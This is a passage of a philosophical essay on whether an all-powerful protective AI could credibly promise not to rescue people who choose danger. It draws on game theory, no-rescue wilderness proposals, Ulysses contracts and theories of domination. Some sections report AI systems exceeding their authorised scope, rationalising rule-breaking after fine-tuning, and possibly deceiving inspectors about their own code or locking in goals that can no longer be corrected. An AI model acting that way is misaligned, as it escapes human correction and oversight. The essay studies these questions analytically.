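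The protector could instead try to change what it wants. Merely deciding to let climbers die may not be enough, for a reason the American philosopher Gregory Kavka described in 1983. In his puzzle, a toxin makes anyone who drinks it ill for a day, and a billionaire offers a person a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink it the next afternoon. She will have the money before it is time to drink, so she will then have no reason to drink. Since she knows this at midnight, it is hard to see how she could sincerely intend to. A protector that only decides to let a climber fall has the same problem.

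If the machine edited its aims so that it no longer wanted to save people on this cliff, it would have no reason to change its mind and no wish to edit its aims back. Hobbes's sovereign is free because he can repeal a law when he comes to dislike it, but this machine would never come to dislike its promise. It also has a reason to make the edit now, because the edit is worth 10 units a climb by its present aims.

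The danger is that the machine gets the edit wrong. If it becomes indifferent to deaths on one cliff, it may also be indifferent when a school bus goes over the edge. It could instead give great weight to keeping promises, but then it would keep a foolish promise just as firmly. The climber would still have to believe that the machine had made the edit.

The machine could also give up the means of seeing or reaching the cliff. Blinding itself wouldn't be enough if it could restore its sight or guess from the climber's empty car that she was in trouble. But it would need to be helpless only briefly, since a fall from 45 metres lasts about three seconds. If the machine and all its equipment stayed at least 450,000 kilometres away, somewhat farther than the Moon, help couldn't arrive before she hit the ground, because neither news of the fall nor the help itself can travel faster than light.

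The machine could bind itself by moving far away and leaving nothing behind to act for it, but this would only keep it from preventing quick deaths. It would have plenty of time to return for a climber who lay on a ledge for two days with a broken leg. It would also be too far away to save anyone else on Earth from a quick death, including people who had never asked it to leave.

The protector could more easily bind itself not to revive people from stored copies. If it destroys the only copy of a climber's mind before she climbs, it can't recover what the copy contained, because it can't change the past. A climber who thinks revival from a copy would save her can therefore have the protector make her death closer to permanent. She still has to trust that it kept no other copy and won't catch her before she dies.

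### A guard, or a key

A second agent might stop the machine from interfering. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), a theoretical study of when people can trust an autonomous agent's reports about itself, treats commitment as a property of the whole arrangement around the agent. It assumes a verifier that blocks or cancels any departure from the agreed policy. That is reasonable for an office assistant that needs permission to spend money, but whether anything could block an all-powerful machine is most of what the climber wants to know.

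The guard would have to be strong enough to stop the machine, at least around the cliff, and would have to want to. If the climber fell, a benevolent guard would face the same choice as the machine, and could save her by letting the machine through. An indifferent guard would be better at stopping the machine, but people would then share the world with a very strong agent that didn't care whether they lived. Tegmark's Gatekeeper is close to this kind of guard.

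Schelling (1956) describes in *An Essay on Bargaining* how easily a third party can undo a commitment. Suppose a buyer would pay $20,000 for a house but wants to insist on $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Once the seller knows about the bet, he has to accept the lower price. But the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel it. The commitment holds only if the third party is hard to reach or has his own reasons to refuse. On the cliff, the machine and the guard can reach each other instantly, and both would have reason to cancel.

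The machine could promise the climbers not to intervene unless they release it, much as someone can release a friend from a promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) studies AI agents in a simulated workplace chat where several people give an agent instructions, and concludes that standing, not rank, should decide who may release the agent. On that principle, the mayor of a climber's town couldn't cancel the machine's promise to that climber.

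If the climber can release the machine from its promise at any moment, though, she will do so as she slips, and she is in danger only if she can't do it in time. The release therefore needs a delay. If it took effect after 24 hours, she could still change her mind about later climbs, but she couldn't summon rescue during a fall. The promise would last at most a day longer than she wanted.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* describes such a request. A young Russian nobleman, who expects to inherit a large estate, signs a document giving the land to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he later begs her. In middle age he does beg her. She may feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that the older one can't release her from it. The machine could likewise treat the climber at the foot of the cliff and the climber in mid-air as different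 people, but three seconds seems too short for her to become someone else. It seems more natural to say that the falling woman is entitled to cancel her own request, and that the delay is a rule she accepted.

The delay sets when the machine is permitted to act, but doesn't prevent it from acting earlier. Good enough encryption can keep the machine from reading a file, but a lock can't keep it from catching a falling climber if it is strong enough to break the lock.

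### Reasons to believe the promise

The machine might keep its promise not to rescue because people would stop believing it otherwise. In the game above, letting the climber fall is 970 units worse than rescuing them. But if one rescue would convince everybody that the machine always relents, each later climb would lose the 10 units that real danger adds. Keeping the promise would then be better if the machine expected more than 97 later climbs. On a cliff with a thousand climbs a year, the machine would gain far more by protecting its reputation than by making one rescue.

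A few refusals would be enough to build that reputation. Suppose a climber thinks there is a one in ten chance that the machine always keeps its promise, and that otherwise it would relent in four falls out of five. Each refusal then multiplies the odds that the machine always keeps its promise by five. The climber would be about 74% sure of this after two deaths and about 99% sure after four, but the machine would have to allow the first death when hardly anyone believed that it would.

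Pledging its reputation binds the machine only if people can see what it does. Schelling regarded such a pledge as a powerful commitment, and sometimes the only one available, but he noted that it needs publicity. If nobody can observe the outcome, there is no reputation to lose. The machine could secretly save a climber and stage her death, which would preserve its reputation for not rescuing people. Other climbers who knew this would have to doubt every death they heard about.

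Reputation also gives the machine less reason to let people fall as the last climb approaches. If everyone knew the date of that climb, the machine would have no reputation to protect on that day and would catch anyone who fell. Climbers would expect this, so the machine would have no reputation to protect on the climb before it either, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier climb. The German economist Reinhard Selten described this problem in 1978, using the example of a chain store that threatens to undercut new competitors. He doubted that real people would follow the argument all the way back. The problem doesn't arise if climbing has no known end.

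If people can't rely on the machine's record, they might inspect how it makes decisions. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that chooses for her and can read the other player's program. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines the equilibrium as a situation where neither player could do better by replacing her program after seeing the other's.

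The idea is easiest to see in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. Suppose each submits a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it, and otherwise betrays. Both programs cooperate, and a player who switched to a program that betrays would only cause the other program to betray her. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a more flexible program, FairBot, which looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

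Commitments written into these programs are believable because anyone can read the programs and nobody can change them after submitting them. In the cliff case, only the machine's program would have to be readable. If it included a rule against intervening there, and people could prove that nothing else in the program would override the rule, they would have excellent reason to believe that the machine would not intervene.

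Researchers can already do this for very simple agents. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves what happens between every pair of programs in a library of eight, and verifies the proofs in Lean, a proof-checking system. An AI system produced some of the proofs. But a mind able to run a world would be a much longer program than FairBot. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* acknowledges that program equilibrium faces serious practical hurdles, and uses language models to judge what a program is likely to do, without a formal proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, the best models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about such programs. That accuracy would be useful for predicting a trading partner, but a climber whose life depends on the prediction might want it to be higher.

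She would also need to know that the program she inspected is the one that runs the machine, and that the machine hasn't built another one without the rule. An all-powerful machine could deceive her on either point, and could even supply the tools she used. Inspection would therefore be most convincing if people did it while the machine was still weak enough to check independently, and if the machine couldn't alter the rule as it grew stronger.

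Promises by present AI systems often fail for the more ordinary reason that the system can't keep them. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies agents that make such promises, such as a call from a colleague they can't contact. Whether a promise is empty depends partly on whether the agent can act after the conversation, remember earlier sessions, or place obligations on anyone else. The protector could easily act and remember. Binding others would be harder, because its promise wouldn't automatically apply to a copy or a successor, and either could still catch the climber.

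AI systems don't yet reliably stay within the limits their developers set. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that an earlier model, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, completed attacks on simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs.

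### Wilderness without rescue

People have also proposed areas exempt from human rescue. In the 1980s, Leo McAvoy and Daniel Dustin, American researchers on outdoor recreation, argued for wilderness areas where the government would not rescue anyone. Visitors would know this before they entered and would be responsible for their own safety. McAvoy complained in 1987 that people wanted high adventure but expected others to pay when things went wrong. Another supporter suggested licensing visitors to make sure they were prepared.

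A contributor to the forum discussion *What ever happened to the proposals for no-rescue zones for backpackers?* traced such proposals from 1983 to 2013 and found no evidence that anyone had put one into practice. The search was informal, but nobody in the discussion offered a counterexample.

As the person who asked the question remembered it, the main objection was that no agency could refuse the tearful mother of a lost and injured son. A 1995 source quoted in the discussion similarly predicts that climbers in trouble will call for help, and that if they don't, their families will call politicians, who will demand a rescue. This is the two-step game again, and the agencies seem to have foreseen the second step. Their refusal to promise not to rescue is evidence that they doubted they could keep that promise, but nobody knows how many deaths they would have allowed before giving in.

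One contributor also asked whether the police could enter a no-rescue zone after an assault. If they could, an injured hiker could get help by claiming that someone had attacked her, and if they couldn't, the zone would attract people planning a murder. Someone who was already lost might also wander in without seeing a sign. Anyone designing an exempt domain for the machine would have to answer the same questions, though the machine would have less trouble telling an assault from a fall.

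Fear of lawsuits probably also mattered, and a 1994 source thought the legal climate made the idea unlikely to succeed. But the law was not wholly against it. In 1987 an inexperienced climber, Ben Johnson, died after a fall in Grand Teton National Park, and his parents sued because rangers hadn't started a search as soon as they heard of possible trouble. The Los Angeles Times' *Court Limits Suits on Backcountry Perils* reports that a federal appeals court rejected the claim because the law protects officials who must use their judgement in such decisions. The court also noted that many visitors value climbing as an experience free from government interference. The ruling left rangers some freedom to wait, but did not permit them to ignore a known emergency.

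Coon's *Hike at Your Own Risk* later made a legal case for no-rescue areas on government land. He argues that they would discourage inexperienced hikers, spare rescue teams danger and expense, and serve the Wilderness Act's aim of leaving the land unimpaired. If the machine did the rescuing, the danger and expense would disappear. The concern about inexperienced hikers would remain, but rescuing them would be a kinder way to address it.

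### Debts, deposits and blood

Governments have sometimes kept a promise not to rescue. In 1790 the US Congress took over the debts the states had run up in the War of Independence. Half a century later, after a financial panic, eight states and the Territory of Florida stopped paying their debts. Creditors hoped Congress would take over these debts too, but it refused and held to that decision. Some creditors never got their money back, and in 1842 European bankers refused to lend to the federal government itself. Many states then wrote limits on borrowing into their constitutions. In his Nobel lecture, the economist Thomas Sargent treated the episode as a case where a government accepted serious harm to change what people expected of it.

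Congress found it easier to keep refusing to take over the states' debts because doing so would have been expensive, and taxpayers in states that had borrowed little did not want to pay for those that had borrowed a lot. Many of the disappointed creditors were also foreigners who could not vote. The machine would have no taxpayers to hold it back, and it would have to refuse to rescue a climber who might be screaming for help.

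American bank regulators were less firm in 2023. The government insures bank deposits up to $250,000, and most of the money at Silicon Valley Bank was above that limit. When the bank failed on Friday 10 March, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation announced that uninsured depositors would get part of their money the following week and a certificate for the rest. On Sunday, officials announced that all depositors could access all their money on Monday, because they feared runs on other banks.

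The regulators hadn't promised to refuse in every case, because the law allowed an exception when a bank's failure threatened the whole financial system. Still, they abandoned the limit within two days of its being tested. The shareholders, whose losses worried officials less, got no such help. In both cases the governments acted as the game predicts, refusing when rescue was expensive and relenting when refusal seemed worse. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they give the climber little reason to expect a machine to stand firm when it would lose nothing by rescuing her.

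Hospitals provide a more encouraging example of protectors binding themselves. Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions for religious reasons, and doctors generally respect an adult's refusal even when a transfusion would be simple and the patient will die without it. In 1979 a doctor gave blood to an unconscious woman who carried a card refusing it. She recovered and sued him, and in 1990 Ontario's Court of Appeal upheld her award of $20,000.

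Doctors can therefore let a patient die at her request, even when they could easily save her. They think the decision is hers, and they don't see respecting it as indifference to her life. A machine that respected the climber's decision in the same way would have a reason to let the climber fall that the two-step game leaves out. But the patient's doctors know that a court would uphold her decision. A patient who is awake can also change her mind and accept the blood, so patients who die have usually had more time to reconsider than the climber's three seconds.

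Premise 6 is therefore too strong. A machine can change what it wants, move out of range, destroy a stored copy, or simply keep its word when a climber has asked it to. But it can't both keep its full power over the cliff and give people an outside guarantee that it won't use that power. They would have to trust its character, though they wouldn't need to be certain. If they thought it would keep its promise nine times in ten, they would believe the danger on a 2% cliff was 1.8%, which is close enough to the truth for anyone deciding whether to test a hold.

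## What a promise not to rescue would cost

If people can rely on the machine's promise, the danger in its exempt domains is real, and people will die there. Suppose 1% of ten billion people enter such places, and each has a one in a thousand chance of dying there in a year, roughly an American logger's annual risk of dying at work. Then 100,000 of the 100 million entrants would die each year, and the machine could have prevented all of these deaths with almost no effort. According to premise 7, nothing the entrants gained would justify this.

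The risk also builds up for anyone who stays. The chance of surviving fifty such years is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%, so the domain would kill about one long-term resident in twenty.

### What the danger would have to be worth

Governments put a price on small risks of death when they decide, for example, whether to straighten a dangerous road. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values a "statistical life" at $14.2 million in analyses with a 2025 base year. The figure reflects what people will give up to reduce a risk, not the price of a particular person's life. If a thousand people would each pay $14,200 to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

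An entrant accepts a risk of that size every year, so by the official figure real danger must be worth at least $14,200 a year to her, or about $39 a day. That comes to at least $1.42 trillion a year for all 100 million entrants.

Some people seem to value dangerous pursuits that highly. Roughly 1% of the climbers who go above base camp on Everest die there, and the same method would price that risk at $142,000, on top of the cost of the expedition. But they also go for the summit and the achievement, and the machine could let them climb the same mountain and catch them if they fell. The $14,200 has to be the value that danger adds to a guarded climb. No market shows what people would pay for that, because no one has ever been able to compare a perfectly guarded mountain with an ordinary one.

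The official figure is also an average for Americans. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* mentions job choices and purchases as private decisions in which safety matters, but people who would enter an exempt domain are unlikely to weigh safety as the average worker or shopper does. They may mind risk less, or enjoy it. The method is meant for small risks. It would price one climb on the 2% cliff at $284,000, but we have little reason to trust it at that level, and it gives no price at which someone should accept certain death. It also leaves out most of what her death would mean to her family.

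The figure may also greatly understate what she stands to lose, because it comes from people who expect to live for some decades more. If the protector has ended disease and ageing, she might be giving up a thousand years rather than forty. If every year of life is worth the same, the danger would have to be worth 25 times as much to her, or $355,000 a year.

Even a perfectly accurate price for the risk would show only that it was worth taking before anyone knew who would die, but the machine has to decide whether to save a particular woman who is already falling.

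### The duty of easy rescue

In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. He thinks he ought to wade in, although he will muddy his clothes. He argues that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, and the machine could rescue the child without making even the small sacrifice he describes.

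Human rescuers often have a better excuse than the machine, which can save everyone. In 1985 the climber Simon Yates was lowering his partner Joe Simpson, who had broken a leg, down a mountain in Peru. Simpson ended up hanging where Yates could neither see nor hear him, and Yates had to choose between cutting the rope and probably dying with him. He cut it, and Simpson survived. *Where the Body Meets the Mountain* (Battin, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports that nearly 60% of the students in a university class would also have cut the rope. A class vote isn't much evidence, but it suggests that people readily excuse someone who would die by holding on.

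American law generally doesn't require people to rescue strangers. Groninger's *No Duty to Rescue* lists five exceptions, including special relationships and cases where someone has taken on responsibility for a rescue. A machine that rescues everyone else in the world has arguably taken on that responsibility, so it would have a weak defense for refusing to rescue someone, even under a rule that lets strangers refuse.

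Whether the climber's consent cancels the duty to rescue her depends on where the duty comes from. If the machine owes it to her, she can waive it, as a lender can forgive a debt. Rescuing her anyway might then wrong her. *The legal status of those who attempt resuscitation* (2006) explains that touching someone without consent can count as battery even if it does no harm. On Singer's principle, however, we should save the child because drowning is bad, and permission doesn't make a death less bad. The climber's consent then matters only because rescue would override her control of her own life and make the cliff less dangerous than climbers want it to be. One rescue would rarely do enough of this damage to outweigh a death, unless it convinced everyone that the machine always relents.

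It is also unclear how much the climber consented to. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood refuses the treatment that would save her, whereas the climber accepted a 2% chance of death while hoping to survive. Her case also differs from that of a gambler, who arguably has to pay when he loses because he accepted both outcomes. The winner of the bet wants the gambler's money, but nobody wants the climber to die, and other climbers want only to know that she could have died.

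### The climber who changes her mind

Suppose she slips, catches a ledge and hangs there shouting for help. Last week she told the machine to ignore her if she called for help.

Psychiatrists face a similar problem when some people with recurring mental illness sign a "Ulysses contract", which asks doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. *Steering clear of Akrasia* (2023), a review of such contracts, describes directives in which patients give up their ability to object if they later lose the capacity to decide. According to Ruhr University Bochum (2023), patients might want this because doctors can usually compel treatment only when there is a risk of significant harm to health. A person in a manic episode may lose her savings or her job before then, and regret it afterwards.

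Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues (2026), in *Ulysses looks back*, describe what they believe is the first published case of someone using one. "Jessica", an Englishwoman in her fifties with bipolar disorder, completed her document in August 2021. She wanted doctors to admit her to hospital if she became severely manic, and to follow "the plan I wrote when I was well". When she relapsed, she accepted the plan at first but rejected it as her mania grew worse, arguing that she had been depressed when she wrote it. There was some truth in this, because the first planning meeting had been postponed when her mood was low. Doctors detained her under mental health law. Almost a year later, after she had recovered, she again said that doctors should follow the document and not what she says when ill.

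The case somewhat supports honouring the earlier choice, because Jessica predicted her own refusal and still approved of the plan after living through it. But she is one patient, who was keen to publish her story, and Stephenson and colleagues note that some people value their mania as part of who they are. The document also had less influence than its name suggests, since only two of the at least 13 professionals who dealt with her during the crisis used it to plan her treatment.

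The climber can make a similar case for her earlier self. She made the decision calmly, knew she would probably beg, and asked the machine to ignore her pleas. If begging cancelled the promise, anyone with time to call for help would be rescued.

There are better reasons to respect what she wants now. Jessica's doctors overrode her because mania had taken away her capacity to decide, but a woman who is terrified of falling to her death may understand her position perfectly well. Even in psychiatry, overriding a competent patient is controversial, and *How to Justify Enforcing a Ulysses Contract When Ulysses is Competent* (2008) treats it as needing a separate justification. People also usually keep the right to withdraw from things that happen to their bodies, as when a boxer gives up mid-round or a volunteer leaves a medical trial.

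English law is similarly cautious about refusals of treatment. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an advance refusal of life-saving treatment must be written, signed and witnessed, and must say that it applies even if life is at risk. A patient who still has capacity can withdraw it without writing anything. In 2003 a judge let doctors give blood to an unconscious young woman who had signed a refusal as a Jehovah's Witness, because she had since agreed to return to Islam. He held that any doubt about such a refusal should count in favour of saving the patient's life.

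Wrongly rescuing the climber also differs greatly from wrongly letting her die. Stephenson and colleagues discuss the "thank you" theory, on which compulsory treatment can be justified if the patient regains capacity and later approves. A patient who was wrongly treated can at least complain, and so can a climber who resents being saved by the machine, but not one it wrongly lets die. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he would survive the Sirens, whereas the climber's contract would keep help away.

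The machine should therefore honour a competent plea when the climber has had some time to consider it. This need not remove most of the danger. Suppose a fifth of the people who die in exempt domains live for more than an hour after their accident, and all of them ask for help. If the promise lapsed an hour after a plea, the machine would save 20,000 people a year, and the yearly risk would fall only from 1 in 1,000 to 0.8 in 1,000. The other 80,000 would die too quickly to reconsider for long. If they were adults who understood the risk and valued the danger more than the safety they gave up, premise 7, that nothing could justify those deaths, is too strong, because they were risking their own lives.

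### People who did not choose

That defence fails for children. If the exempt domains are towns, and a quarter of the 100 million entrants are under eighteen and face the same risk, 25,000 of the people who die each year are children. Their parents may have valued the danger highly, but a child born there has never traded safety for anything. Giving her life a higher monetary value doesn't help, because somebody else would still be accepting the risk for her. PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided in 2024 to count a child's life at twice the value of an adult's, then went back to a single value in February 2026.

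Courts have limited the risks parents may take on their children's behalf. In 1944 the US Supreme Court wrote that parents may be free to become martyrs themselves, but not to make martyrs of their children. Judges have since repeatedly allowed hospitals to give blood to the children of Jehovah's Witnesses over their parents' objections. By the same reasoning, the machine should rescue every child, even if her parents have signed an agreement that it won't.

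A promise not to rescue adults could have grim results. If a mother and her six-year-old daughter fall together, the machine catches the daughter and lets the mother die. A child who grows up under the machine's protection may learn to be careless and then lose that protection at eighteen. The machine could instead protect everyone born in the domain until they ask it to stop. Anyone who refused to give up protection would need somewhere else to live, and everyone would need enough experience of the world outside to make a real choice.

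A climber who dies can also leave dependants behind. Her son never agreed to lose his mother, though the same is true of a soldier's son or a logger's. Societies let parents do dangerous work, usually because somebody needs the work done. The machine's makers could admit parents only if they had arranged for someone to look after their children, but the children would still miss a parent who died.

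If the machine won't rescue someone, other people will try. Suppose a man sees his wife on the ledge and climbs down to her. If the machine protects him as a rescuer, couples can get round the promise by taking turns to need help. If it doesn't, both may die. The law often holds the person who caused the danger responsible to the rescuer. According to CLIC, a Hong Kong legal information service, a man who ignores warning signs and walks onto thin ice may owe a duty of care to someone who tries to pull him out. But the wife could do little to meet that duty from the ledge, and her husband would go to her even if she told him not to.

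If the protector promised not to rescue anyone in some domain, a person's attempt to rescue someone there would at least have a point. Yudkowsky worried that in a perfectly safe world nobody would ever save a loved one's life. In the exempt domain people could, but only because someone they loved might otherwise die.

### Threats from inside

The deaths considered so far are all of people inside the domain. But if the machine doesn't watch what happens there, someone could develop a virus that would kill people who had never gone near it. Anyone who wanted to build such a weapon would have good reason to choose a domain the machine had promised to ignore.

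Even a very small chance of this could outweigh the deaths of the entrants. Suppose there are a thousand exempt domains, and in each one there is a one in a million chance per year that someone releases a weapon that kills a billion people. The expected number of deaths is

1,000 × 0.000001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000,000 a year,

ten times the number of entrants who die. These figures are invented, but they show why the machine can't ignore an exempt domain merely because disasters there are unlikely.

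Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, gives a related reason to leave a protector some power to intervene. He imagines a future in which people with a friendly superintelligence become decadent and fearful, and decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort. If the machine can never act against their interests, they destroy or dominate all other sentient life, but a machine that can act against them when that is right stops them. Luck prefers the second machine, although it leaves people less free.

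The obvious remedy is for the machine to watch everything in the domain and act only when people outside are in danger. It would let the climber fall but destroy the virus. This narrows the exemption considerably, because people inside lose their privacy and the machine has to decide when a student growing bacteria in a shed has become a threat. It must also distinguish real threats from tricks. If a lost hiker starts a forest fire that spreads towards the next town, the machine would have to put out the fire and then leave her where she was.

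Watching also makes the promise less believable. A machine close enough to stop a virus is close enough to catch a climber, so she again has to rely on its character to keep the promise. It could move out of range and leave behind simple detectors that recognise only dangerous pathogens, but they would miss any weapon their designers hadn't thought of. Inspecting everything at the border would preserve more privacy, but it wouldn't stop people from sending a dangerous program out by radio.

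### Mistakes and bad lessons

Sometimes the promise will be a mistake. Suppose warmer summers loosen the rock, and the yearly risk rises from the expected one in a thousand to one in a hundred. A million entrants would then die each year. If the machine has edited its aims so that it will always keep its promise, people may not be able to change them back. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought whose members fear this problem on a larger scale, where nobody could ever change the goals of a superintelligence that was running with the wrong ones. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, similarly warns that fixing a machine's motives in place makes it more likely to act on an idea of people's interests that they don't share.

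A contributor to the forum discussion *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* asks why anyone would bind a benevolent superintelligence with rules at all. People bind governments largely because they don't fully trust them, and any fixed rule will sometimes apply where everyone would want an exception. In an exempt domain, some people also want a rule against rescue because they want the danger, but people die when they need an exception and the rule doesn't allow one.

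Short promises would limit the damage. A climber needs the machine to stay away for only a day, and a town could renew its exemption every year. In the case of the loosened rock, a one-year promise would allow at most about a million deaths before people could end it, while a permanent one would allow a million every year. The climber would lose almost nothing under a short promise, since her climb is just as dangerous with a promise that expires tomorrow as with a permanent one.

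The machine's makers would also be accountable for the deaths. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that when an AI's rules coerce people, the main coercer is whoever set the rules. If that is right, the makers could hardly blame the machine for a death that resulted from a promise they wrote into it.

Another possible harm is that a machine trained to let people die in one setting might care less about people in every setting. This is a conjecture. No published experiment seems to have trained a model to withhold rescue and then tested how it behaved elsewhere, but studies of current language models offer related evidence. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) investigates why models that learn to write insecure code can start behaving badly in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) finds the same effect in models fine-tuned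 on incorrect data, whether or not they had safety training beforehand.

Training towards a good aim can also have unwanted effects. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) found that a model fine-tuned to be helpful scored lower on compassion towards animals than the base model (d = 1.12), while fine-tuning on coding made no significant difference. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained models on fifteen different values and found that teaching one value also changed how often the models expressed others, sometimes contrasting ones. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained models to follow a set of rules, then rewarded them for breaking one by giving harmful answers. In 92% of their harmful answers, these models first argued that their rules did not apply. A model that got the same rewards without the earlier training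 on the rules did so in only 34%. A machine with one exception to its rule against letting people die might similarly find reasons to extend that exception.

None of these experiments involved anything like a person's informed refusal of help. Doctors learn to respect such refusals without becoming indifferent to their other patients, perhaps because they learn it as part of respecting patients. Arora and colleagues also found that training in positive values made models safer. So what a machine learns from being trained not to rescue climbers at the cliff might depend on whether its makers teach it to respect the climbers' choices or to treat their lives there as unimportant.

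### Living by permission

Even if the machine keeps its promise, the climber may feel that her cliff is dangerous only because the machine allows it to be. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit has developed a theory of freedom that gives this complaint some support. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he holds that one agent dominates another in a choice if it has the power to interfere more or less at will, even if it never does. Interference includes removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions but lets her speak. Because she speaks with his permission, she lacks what Pettit calls freedom as non-domination.

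On this account, a known protector removes the option of a deadly climb. A hidden protector misrepresents the climb to the climber and dominates her without her knowledge, since Pettit thinks a person can be dominated and learn of it only afterwards. A machine that promises to stay away gives her the option back, but if it could still break the promise at will, it is like the employer, and she would be freer if it had moved out of range.

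Sparrow applied Pettit's theory to friendly superintelligence and concluded that people would be its pets. A kind owner may let a dog roam the house, but the owner can take that freedom away at any time. Citizens can check a government because they could overthrow it, and Sparrow doubts that people could overthrow a superintelligence. He doesn't think a guarantee that the superintelligence would never want to harm people is enough, because it would still have the power to harm them.

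The political philosopher Ian Carter and others reject this view of freedom. They think power reduces a person's freedom only to the extent that it makes interference likely. On their view, if there is one chance in a million that the employer will ever fire the worker for speaking, she has lost almost no freedom. The dispute resembles the one about whether danger depends on how probable a harm is or on how easily it could happen. The philosopher Thomas Simpson has objected that Pettit's standard is impossible to meet, because enough of a person's neighbours acting together could always overpower her. Pettit replies that, for ordinary power, people need only enough security to look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The climber couldn't look at the machine that way, because her only security against it is its own restraint.

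The American philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the more serious complaint is being another person's inferior. As Pettit describes his view, this subordination exists only between individual people in real relationships who are aware of it, so a machine couldn't subordinate anyone. Kolodny accepts, though, that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable too. His view may comfort a climber who dislikes being looked down on, but not one who dislikes having to trust the machine.

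Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but doubts that this must be bad. He points out that a good God would dominate them for the same reasons, and many people hope such a God exists. Parents dominate their children too, and he cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that children couldn't have adequate care and intimacy otherwise. Luck would accept a protector that left people as free as it could while keeping the power to intervene when that was right, though he isn't very confident that a superintelligence would be like this. The comparison with parents is weaker for adults, as he admits, because children usually grow up to be their parents' equals, while the climber will never be the machine's equal.

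Several recent papers apply Pettit's theory to AI. *Digital Domination* (2025) uses it to criticise the power that present AI gives some people over others, and argues that the weaker party needs some power to counter the stronger. That is difficult to provide when the stronger party is a superintelligence. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), the usual remedy for domination is to reform an institution, for example by restricting its mandate or replacing its officials. But this works only if people can still monitor and overrule the institution. If the domination comes from a gap in ability, there is no institution to reform, and the paper concludes that the theory probably needs new work to handle such cases.

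*The Veto Variable* (2026) compares Pettit's view with Frankfurt's view that Jones, the person being watched, is no less responsible for what he does if the watcher never has to act. The paper replies that freedom depends on who keeps the watcher idle. The climber is free of the machine if it leaves her alone because she could stop it, but not if it leaves her alone because it has decided to, even though the two climbs might look exactly the same.

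She would therefore need a veto that the machine couldn't overcome. But *The Veto Variable* notes that a veto humans could use for any reason would give them arbitrary power over the machine, which would be objectionable if the machine were the kind of being that freedom as non-domination protects. The veto could also give some people a new way to dominate others. If any one climber could switch the machine off, everyone who relied on it to survive would need her permission to go on living.
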